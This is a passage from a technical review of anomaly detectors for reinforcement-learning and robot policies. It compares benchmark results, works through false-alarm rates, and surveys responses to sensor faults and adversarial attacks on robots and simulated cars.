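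The study introduces a detector called ACTI, short for action-conditioned transition irreversibility. It addresses a weakness of ordinary transition models, whose error rises when a normal event is hard to predict. ACTI uses two models. The forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The backward model starts from the next state and the same action, and predicts the state that came before. Each model treats its errors as Gaussian, which gives a probability density for every transition, and the detector subtracts one log-density from the other:

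$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Suppose both log-densities are about −2 in normal flight, so that $i_t$ is zero. When a leg touches the ground, both might fall to −8, which would leave $i_t$ at zero. If a fault lowered the forward log-density to −8 but the backward one only to −5, $i_t$ would be −3.

The detector then measures how far $i_t$ lies from its clean average at that time step, in standard deviations:

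$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

If the clean average is 0 and the standard deviation 0.6, the fault in the example has a $z_t$ of 5. The anomaly score is the mean of $z_t$ over the last 20 steps. Counting deviations in both directions was essential. In Breakout, it gave an AUROC of 0.922 for faults of medium severity, while using $i_t$ or its negative directly gave 0.548 or less.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen detectors. The table shows ten of them. All the thresholds were set for a target FPR of about 5%.

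| Detector | AUROC | FPR at 95% TPR | Delay, in steps | Microseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| ACTI with an added distance score | 0.957 | 13.0% | 15.9 | 1.9 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 15.0% | 17.5 | 1.7 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 | 222 |
| Single forward model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 20.6% | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| Window statistics | 0.898 | 22.1% | 38.9 | 14 |
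| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 | 2.6 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 82.9% | 225.3 | 15 |

ACTI's AUROC was 0.041 higher than PEDM's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.037 to 0.044. The gap was largest for weak faults. At the lowest of five severity levels, ACTI's AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827. At the highest levels, the transition models had nearly equal AUROCs.

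### What produced the lead?

The backward model, ACTI's distinctive part, did not measurably improve detection. Mittag and colleagues compared ACTI with a control that used only the forward model, with the same calibration and averaging. ACTI's AUROC was 0.002 lower, which was not statistically significant, and the control raised alarms about two steps sooner. A version with only the backward model also did about as well as the full detector.

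They offer two explanations. Comparing each score with its clean average at that step may already remove much of the difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel. The two models also learn from the same transitions and actions, so their errors may be too similar for the difference between them to be informative. They recommend the forward-only version.

Averaging over 20 steps helped the most, adding 0.040 for faults of medium severity, but it lengthened the delay by four steps. Giving the models access to the action added 0.010 and shortened the delay by about six steps. An earlier pilot had put the benefit of the action at 0.09, nine times as high, because it used only one policy and compared late steps with early ones instead of evaluating at matched times.

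The gain from averaging is about as large as ACTI's lead over PEDM. PEDM's score uses the error at a single step, and the study does not test PEDM with an averaged score. Averaging might close much of the gap, though PEDM would still be far slower to compute than ACTI.

Using a separate clean average for each time step, instead of one for the whole run, raised the AUROC by 0.009 and cut the detection delay by 16 steps. Drift in clean scores therefore harms a working detector as well as distorting its evaluation. Per-step averages require runs that all start the same way, so that step 300 falls at roughly the same point in the task each time. A factory robot that works continuously has no such starting point, so its operator would have to identify the phase of the task another way.

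### Only four faults qualified in all six tasks

The averages in the November study cover four faults: Gaussian noise, dropped readings, the regime switch and the stuck actuator, which is the general form of the stuck engine. Mittag and colleagues chose five severity levels based only on how much each fault altered the runs of a pilot policy, so that they couldn't pick levels that favoured one detection method. They excluded a fault from a task if raising its severity sometimes weakened its effect, if it had too few distinct levels, or if it made the simulator unstable.

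Of the 54 combinations of task and fault, 39 passed. The original minimum was six faults per task, but this proved impossible, so it was lowered to four before any detector was run.

The procedure guards against one bias but leaves a fairly easy set of faults. In OOD-RL-Bench, the best detector's AUROC on these four faults ranged from 0.919 to at least 0.998. Three of the four only alter recordings. Delayed observations and action-dependent dynamics, the two hardest faults in July, each failed to qualify in four of the six tasks.

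The results were less even in the 15 combinations that qualified only in particular tasks, though ACTI or one of its variants came first in ten of them. On action-dependent dynamics, ACTI reached an AUROC of 0.89 in Breakout and PEDM only 0.60, but no detector exceeded 0.65 in Acrobot. On delayed observations, PEDM reached 0.733 in LunarLander and ACTI about 0.68, while DEXTER with a cumulative sum did best in Breakout, with 0.720. The overall average is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector when an operator expects mainly delays.

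### What the error rates mean in use

A policy that plays an Atari game at 60 frames per second and acts on every fourth frame makes 15 decisions a second, or 54,000 an hour. An FPR of 5% then produces

$$54{,}000 \times 0.05 = 2{,}700$$

false alarms an hour. They would often come in groups, because a score averaged over 20 steps changes slowly. If each group lasted 20 steps, the operator would still face 135 separate interruptions an hour, more than two a minute.

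Most alarms would also be false when faults are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is perturbed and the operator wants a TPR of 95%, for which ACTI has an FPR of 12.8%. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.128} = 0.74\%,$$

or about one in 136.

To have one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the operator would need an FPR of about one in 432,000 steps. The 20 clean runs that Mittag and colleagues use to set a threshold in LunarLander contain at most 10,000 steps, too few to estimate a rate that low. The operator would have to record clean runs for several shifts, or assume a shape for the extreme end of the score distribution.

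*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on a simulated humanoid robot with 15 kinds of fault, and allowed a false alarm in only 0.5% of clean episodes. If an episode had 500 steps and alarms were independent, this would correspond to an FPR of about 0.001% per step, 5,000 times stricter than 5%.

At this level, detectors with a respectable AUROC missed most faults. A recurrent autoencoder with an AUROC of 0.77 had a TPR of 30% to 44% across the four tasks, and an isolation forest with an AUROC of 0.69 had a TPR of 24% to 42%. RAPT, the paper's own recurrent model of normal movement, had an AUROC of 0.92 and a TPR of 67% to 75%. The AUROC gives equal weight to all thresholds, including ones no operator would tolerate, so it can hide differences that matter in use.

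### How realistic are the faults?

None of the nine faults in OOD-RL-Bench is adversarial, and the November study adds no adversarial faults. The rankings therefore don't show how well the detectors catch attacks, and a detector that catches noise with an AUROC of 0.999 might miss an attack entirely. The studies also leave out MDX and the other detectors that use the policy network, so they don't show whether a single detector could cover all three kinds of perturbation. The benchmark's software accepts new faults, so a researcher could add an attack that acts during the run.

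Before these benchmarks, Müller and colleagues argued in 2022 that tests in this field were unrealistically simple. They thought many were ordinary pattern recognition on data from a reinforcement learning agent. For example, a general-purpose image model could probably spot frames from another game. They also doubted that Gaussian noise, dead sensors and miscalibrated sensors are worth detecting, since developers can foresee these faults and train a policy to withstand them. They made an exception for sensor drift, because it changes over time.

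They asked for subtler anomalies that belong to the environment, such as road workers or unknown traffic signs for a self-driving car. In their view, a detector should learn from normal data alone, work without rewards, raise few false alarms and respond within a few steps. They also wanted researchers to plan what happens after an alarm.

The two benchmarks meet several of these requirements. The detectors learn only from clean runs, and in the November study none of them uses rewards. Both studies report false alarms and detection delays. Four of the nine faults act during the run, so the data include the policy's response to them, and gradual drift changes over time.

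The faults only partly answer the critique by Müller and colleagues. Three of the four faults behind ACTI's average are noise, zeros and shifted readings, the kind of simple change to the observations that they objected to. Drift did not qualify in every one of the six tasks. LunarLander has no equivalent of a road worker, and neither study tests a response to an alarm.

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner and Klüttermann, 2025) has since made a similar complaint about anomaly detection in general. It reports that on current benchmarks, a trivial check for extreme values in single features competes with the best deep learning methods. Such a check fails on simple cases, for instance when normal points form a ring and the anomaly lies in the middle, where each coordinate by itself looks ordinary. The paper proposes separate benchmarks for groups of similar applications.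 In reinforcement learning, a range check on each reading would be easy to add to any comparison and would show which faults can be detected without a more complex detector.

### Does combining detectors help?

Running several detectors together could help, since three detectors each rank first on at least one fault in OOD-RL-Bench. The possible gain in accuracy is small. Choosing the best detector for each fault, with perfect foresight, would raise the average AUROC from 0.874 for PEDM alone to 0.893, and all eight detectors struggle with the two hardest faults. A combination could exceed 0.893 only by adding up weak evidence from several detectors. The possible gain in speed is larger, since window statistics raised alarms more than 200 steps before PEDM on average.

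Mittag and colleagues added a second score to ACTI, the Mahalanobis distance of the current observation and action from those in clean runs. They did this because a transition model can miss unfamiliar territory if the agent's movements remain predictable. The hybrid, which weights both scores equally, had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.958 for ACTI alone, and it raised alarms nearly five steps later.

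Weighting the two scores equally may be part of the problem. Suppose a fault raises one score by three standard deviations and the other by one, and their clean fluctuations are independent. The sum rises by 4 and its standard deviation is √2, so the fault stands out by 2.8 standard deviations, less than with the first score alone. The sum is better only if the weaker score reacts at least 41% as strongly as the other. The distance score alone had an average AUROC of 0.862. It did comparatively well in Acrobot, where the hybrid beat ACTI by 0.966 to 0.951. The four faults also seldom create the situation the second score was meant for, so the experiment is a weak test of the idea.

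Munn and colleagues paired detectors with a range check, which flags any reading outside its normal limits, and raised an alarm if either one did. At their strict false-alarm level, this raised the isolation forest's average TPR from 18% to 34%, so much of what the pair caught was simply out of range. RAPT's TPR fell from 75% to 72% because the check added false alarms that counted toward the same limit. On a physical robot, the check increased the number of detected faults from 54 to 56 out of 63 and added no false alarms in the 15 clean runs, but two more detections are too few to show a reliable benefit.

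They also found that using the highest anomaly score among the sensor channels, instead of the average, raised their TPR measure by 14.3%, since faults often affect only a few channels.

Research on other kinds of data supports combining scores that fail on different inputs. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) reports that two test statistics for generative models complement each other and give a more robust score when combined. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes how to combine several statistics while limiting the false-alarm rate. It adds that nobody can guarantee the TPR without some prior knowledge of the anomalies, so each combination still needs testing on realistic faults.

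Combining detectors helped more clearly when they used different sensors. In *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts*, Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) paired a detector of unusual forces and positions with one that compares camera images to a description of the task. At each moment, the system uses the result from the more confident detector. They tested it on physical robots whose movements came from human demonstrations, not reinforcement learning.

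When a robot had to grasp a box, the camera and force detectors each took about 1.2 seconds to raise an alarm alone, and 0.47 seconds together. The camera showed sooner that the gripper had missed the box, while the force sensor reacted sooner to a jammed gripper. Accuracy was about the same, at 88.1% for the pair and 88.8% for the force detector. In a second task, pouring juice, the pair's accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 84.5% and 75.8% for the separate detectors. Juice dripping down the bottle left the forces normal but was visible to the camera. The hybrid that failed to improve on ACTI computed both of its scores from the same observations and actions, so it had no second source of information.

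## What has been shown on robots and vehicles, and what follows an alarm?

A detector on a real machine must handle motion blur, changing light and people walking through the scene, none of which occur in LunarLander. Few studies have tested detectors under these conditions, and even fewer used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most recent work on robots concerns vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and usually learn from recorded demonstrations.

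### Unfamiliar scenes in front of a robot arm

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested a physical arm that reaches for a door handle. Its policy, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, succeeded in 64% of 25 undisturbed trials on the physical arm. The anomalies were out-of-distribution observations, created by hiding the handle with a hand or an object, or by starting the arm where its camera could not see the handle.

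A separate image network turns each camera frame into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest of about 3,700 embeddings from normal operation. On 467 labelled frames, the detector had a precision of 73.8% and a recall of 82.3%. That works out to 79 correct alarms and 28 false ones, a false positive rate of 7.5%. At 15 frames a second, this is about one false alarm every second. Many of the false alarms came from frames blurred by the arm's own motion.

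After an alarm, the arm pauses for four or five seconds. If the anomaly persists, the arm moves a few centimetres at random, and if that fails too, it returns to a starting position from which the policy is likely to succeed. In 20 trials with anomalies, the policy failed every time on its own and succeeded 15 times with detection and recovery. The pause worked in 3 of 48 attempts, the small movement in 3 of 45, and the reset in 9 of 42. These counts may overstate how well the reset works, because it always came last and a temporary obstruction had more time to disappear before it.

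The same method helped less on a second physical arm, which used Octo, a general-purpose policy trained on demonstrations, to put a toy apple in a bowl. With anomalies, the arm succeeded in 12 of 25 trials without recovery and 15 of 25 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other monitors for physical robots look for signs of failure, whatever the cause. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, combines STAC, the check on overlapping plans, with a vision-language model that tracks the robot's progress. It detected over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and physical tasks, again with policies that imitate demonstrations. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) predict the risk of an action before the robot carries it out. They tested their monitor on simulated and physical robots, but it has to be trained on failed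 runs as well as successful ones.

### An attack on a physical robot

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies adversarial patches, which are computed patterns that cover part of the camera's view. A patch is visible, unlike the faint changes to Atari frames, but an attacker can compute it on a public model and use it against private versions of that model.

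The detector compares two estimates of where the robot is in the image. The first comes from the joint sensors, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration. The second comes from the parts of the image whose features are closer, by Mahalanobis distance, to the robot's than to the background's. Adversarial patches tend to create a false image of the robot or hide the real one, so the two estimates differ. An attacker who controls only the image cannot alter the joint sensors' readings, which therefore provide independent evidence.

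A physical robot arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl. Without the defence, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials and 5 of 20 attacked ones. With the defence, the detector caught all 20 attacks, the system masked the suspicious image regions, and the arm completed the task in 16 of the 20 trials. In simulation, Wang and colleagues added the detector's score to the attacker's objective. Patches that avoided detection then did little more harm than random ones. They acknowledge that an attack on how the policy perceives the object, rather than the robot, could escape detection.

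This policy also learned from demonstrations. No one appears to have published a test of an attack detector on a physical robot whose policy learned by reinforcement learning. Munn and colleagues tested 63 faults on a physical robot, but researchers have apparently tested detectors for random noise on its own only in simulators and on altered recordings.

### Detectors in simulated cars

In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues attacked a reinforcement learning policy in a highway simulator. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The attacks forced it to brake constantly, accelerate constantly or keep changing lanes. Eleven standard anomaly detectors, fitted to the policy network's activations on 500 clean steps, had AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00. The minimum covariance determinant, which MDX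 uses for its robust fit, reached 0.94, and a nearest-neighbour detector reached 1.00.

These AUROCs are for the strongest attack, which has an L2 norm of 3.0. Every input lies between 0 and 1, so an attack of that size must change at least nine inputs. A subtler attack would probably be harder to detect.

Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, tested an emergency-braking policy in the CARLA driving simulator. It also learned by reinforcement learning. Their detector checks whether a transition model's errors still average zero:

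$$\tau = \frac{\bar{D}}{\hat{\sigma}/\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the mean error over T steps and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the estimated standard deviation of the errors. If a fault shifts the errors by 0.3 standard deviations, τ is 0.95 after ten steps and 2.12 after 50, just above the usual 5% threshold of 1.96. The AUROC was 0.82 when the car accelerated 10% harder than in training, and 0.93 in heavy rain at sunset, which made the vision network overestimate distances. The test needs about 50 steps, or five seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 70 metres. It could detect a lasting change during ordinary driving, but not one that begins just before an emergency stop.

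Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, used conformal p-values to warn of unfamiliar images. One version of their detector reconstructs each frame several times, computes a p-value for each reconstruction and combines them. With ten reconstructions, the formula is

$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{10} \varepsilon\, p_k^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon.$$

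At ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so ten of them give about 10 million, while ten p-values of 0.5 give about 0.03. A cumulative sum then adds the logarithm of M over successive frames. Since the reconstructions all come from the same frame, M overstates the evidence, and the alarm threshold has to allow for this.

They tested the method on three driving systems:

- In CARLA, a vision network estimated the distance to a stopped car, and a reinforcement learning policy controlled the brakes. Depending on the settings, the detectors raised 0 to 2 false alarms in 108 normal drives and missed at most 2 of 92 drives with unusually heavy rain. The average delay was 0.6 to 1.2 seconds.
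- Also in CARLA, a policy trained on human driving met black lines painted on the road to mislead it. The method detected all 105 attacks, of which 69 caused a crash.
- On recordings from a real car, the method distinguished sunny residential streets from the cloudy motorway driving used in training. It raised no false alarms in 50 normal sequences and missed at most one of 50 unfamiliar ones. No car acted on these alarms.

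In the braking test, Cai and Koutsoukos chose the settings to meet targets for delay and false alarms, so the results may be optimistic. They also ended each simulation at the alarm, so the experiment doesn't show whether the car had enough distance left to stop. At its starting speed of about 95 km/h, the car would travel 16 to 32 metres during the delay.

### Stop, hand over or carry on

Stopping is the simplest response, and for a robot arm it is often safe. A car needs somewhere to stop. Pintor and colleagues assume that theirs pulls into an emergency lane as soon as the detector reacts, and in their simulation this prevented the crashes that the attacks had caused. But they set the FPR at 10% per step. If false alarms were independent, a clean drive of 40 steps would also end in the emergency lane with a probability of

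$$1 - 0.9^{40} = 98.5\%.$$

Stopping in the driving lane would be worse, because one of the three attacks is meant to cause that. If an alarm stops the machine, an attacker who can trigger alarms at will could also disable it.

An operator can instead hand control to a simpler controller or a person. The replacement must not depend on the faulty sensor, and it needs enough time to act. Santhanam and colleagues point out that an expert controller may not be available. The agent can also skip the suspicious observation, but according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), this requires a task in which the agent need not act on every observation. A falling lander, for example, could not do this because it must keep acting as it descends.

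If a fault does no harm, the best response may be to keep the robot running and record the fault. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a simulated four-legged robot. With three faults in a foot-contact sensor, the robot walked successfully in 76 of 96 episodes, about as often as without them. With the readings repaired, it succeeded in 71, so the repair brought no benefit.

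### Restoring the observation

Xiong and colleagues' 2022 detector and denoiser let the policy continue with an estimate of the true observation. The denoiser intervenes only after an alarm, which limits the damage it can do in clean runs. It restored most of the lost reward for some simulated robots but only a small part for others.

Xiong and colleagues trained the denoiser on two types of attack, and it also helped against two others. Their defence had a higher average reward than a method that retrains the policy under attack in six of ten cases, and a higher worst-case reward in five.

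In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) ran a restoration network on every camera image given to vision-language-action policies in simulation. When black lines covered half of the image, one policy's success rate fell from 90% to 2%, and restoration brought it back to 87%. But on clean images, restoration reduced a second policy's success rate from 43% to 33%. Running the network only after a detector raises an alarm could avoid that loss.

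Even after a correct alarm, restoring the observation can do harm. With Gaussian noise, the first policy succeeded in 87% of runs without restoration and 79% with it. *REVIVE*, a 2026 system for vandalised vehicle cameras, checks each restored frame before using it. If the frame hides objects, adds false ones or differs too much in structure, the system rejects it and signals a degraded mode. The check compares the frame with a clean original, which a moving car doesn't have. A version that works without the original remains future work.

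Ziegler and colleagues repair individual sensor readings. They imitate a reinforcement learning policy with a simpler model that separates the regular gait from corrections and attributes each correction to particular sensors. When the corrections become abnormal, the system treats the sensor that contributes most to them as faulty. If that sensor's reading normally follows the gait, the system replaces it with the usual value for that phase of the step. For most other sensors, it estimates a constant error and subtracts it.

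Across 20 simulated faults, including offsets, drift and frozen readings, the robot walked successfully in 259 of 640 episodes without repair, 382 with online detection and repair, and 451 with repair when the faulty sensor was known in advance. There were no false alarms in 64 fault-free episodes. The choice of faults somewhat inflates the method's results. When Ziegler and colleagues diagnosed faults from earlier runs, success rose by 44 percentage points on nine faults they had selected after early tests, but by only 12 points on the other eleven.

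### Matching the response to the perturbation

Averaging recent readings reduces independent noise, but it works only over a short period. Suppose the lander falls by 0.01 per step and its altimeter has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging the last five readings reduces the noise to 0.022 but makes the estimated height 0.02 too high, because the older readings were taken higher up. The typical error is then 0.030. Averaging 20 readings makes the estimate 0.095 too high, which is worse than the original noise. Averaging also does little about dust on a lens or an attack that pushes the readings in the same direction at every step, because the error persists across readings.

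If an observation has been attacked, a denoiser, an independent sensor or a predicted frame can help recover the correct one. But an unfamiliar observation may already be correct. For example, if the lander really has drifted far to one side, a denoiser trained on normal landings might output a position closer to the pad, and the policy would then steer toward the wrong place.

Backing away can help in an unfamiliar situation. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a simulated robot retraced its movements when failure seemed likely and then tried again, which raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. Returning the arm instantly, without physical movement, raised the rate by 5.7 points. An instant return places the arm more precisely and leaves no time for the scene to change.

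When a fault changes the robot's dynamics but leaves its observations accurate, the robot needs to change its actions. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that infers a loss of motor power from recent observations and adjusts its gait. It tests the policy on flat ground with a physical 68 kg four-legged robot. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains policies for particular motor failures and also tests them on a physical robot. Both papers prepare the robot for faults that the developers foresaw, and they measure how well it walks rather than how well a detector recognises the fault.

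The most direct comparison of responses comes from *ActFovea*, which tested a vision-language-action policy in simulation. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Response | No disturbance | Drifting actions | Delayed images | Pattern over the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 83.1 | 76.2 | 49.3 |
| Limit and smooth the actions | 82.2 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 30.9 |
| Replan more often | 91.7 | 89.9 | 70.7 | 32.4 |
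| Wait for fresh images | 93.1 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 48.5 |
| Response matched to the disturbance | 93.8 | 90.1 | 86.0 | 90.3 |

Frequent replanning works almost as well as the matched response when the actions drift, but it lowers success under the other two disturbances. Waiting for fresh images fails badly under a constant delay because they never arrive. When *ActFovea* could not identify the type of disturbance, success with the pattern over the image fell to 41.7%, lower than with no response.

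When the camera kept repeating one old frame, *ActFovea* abandoned the task and stopped safely in all 2,000 runs, after two small movements on average. Without this stopping rule, the robot made about 259 more movements after the detector had recognised the frozen image. But the disturbances were of known types, and none was Gaussian noise or a computed attack on the policy's observations.
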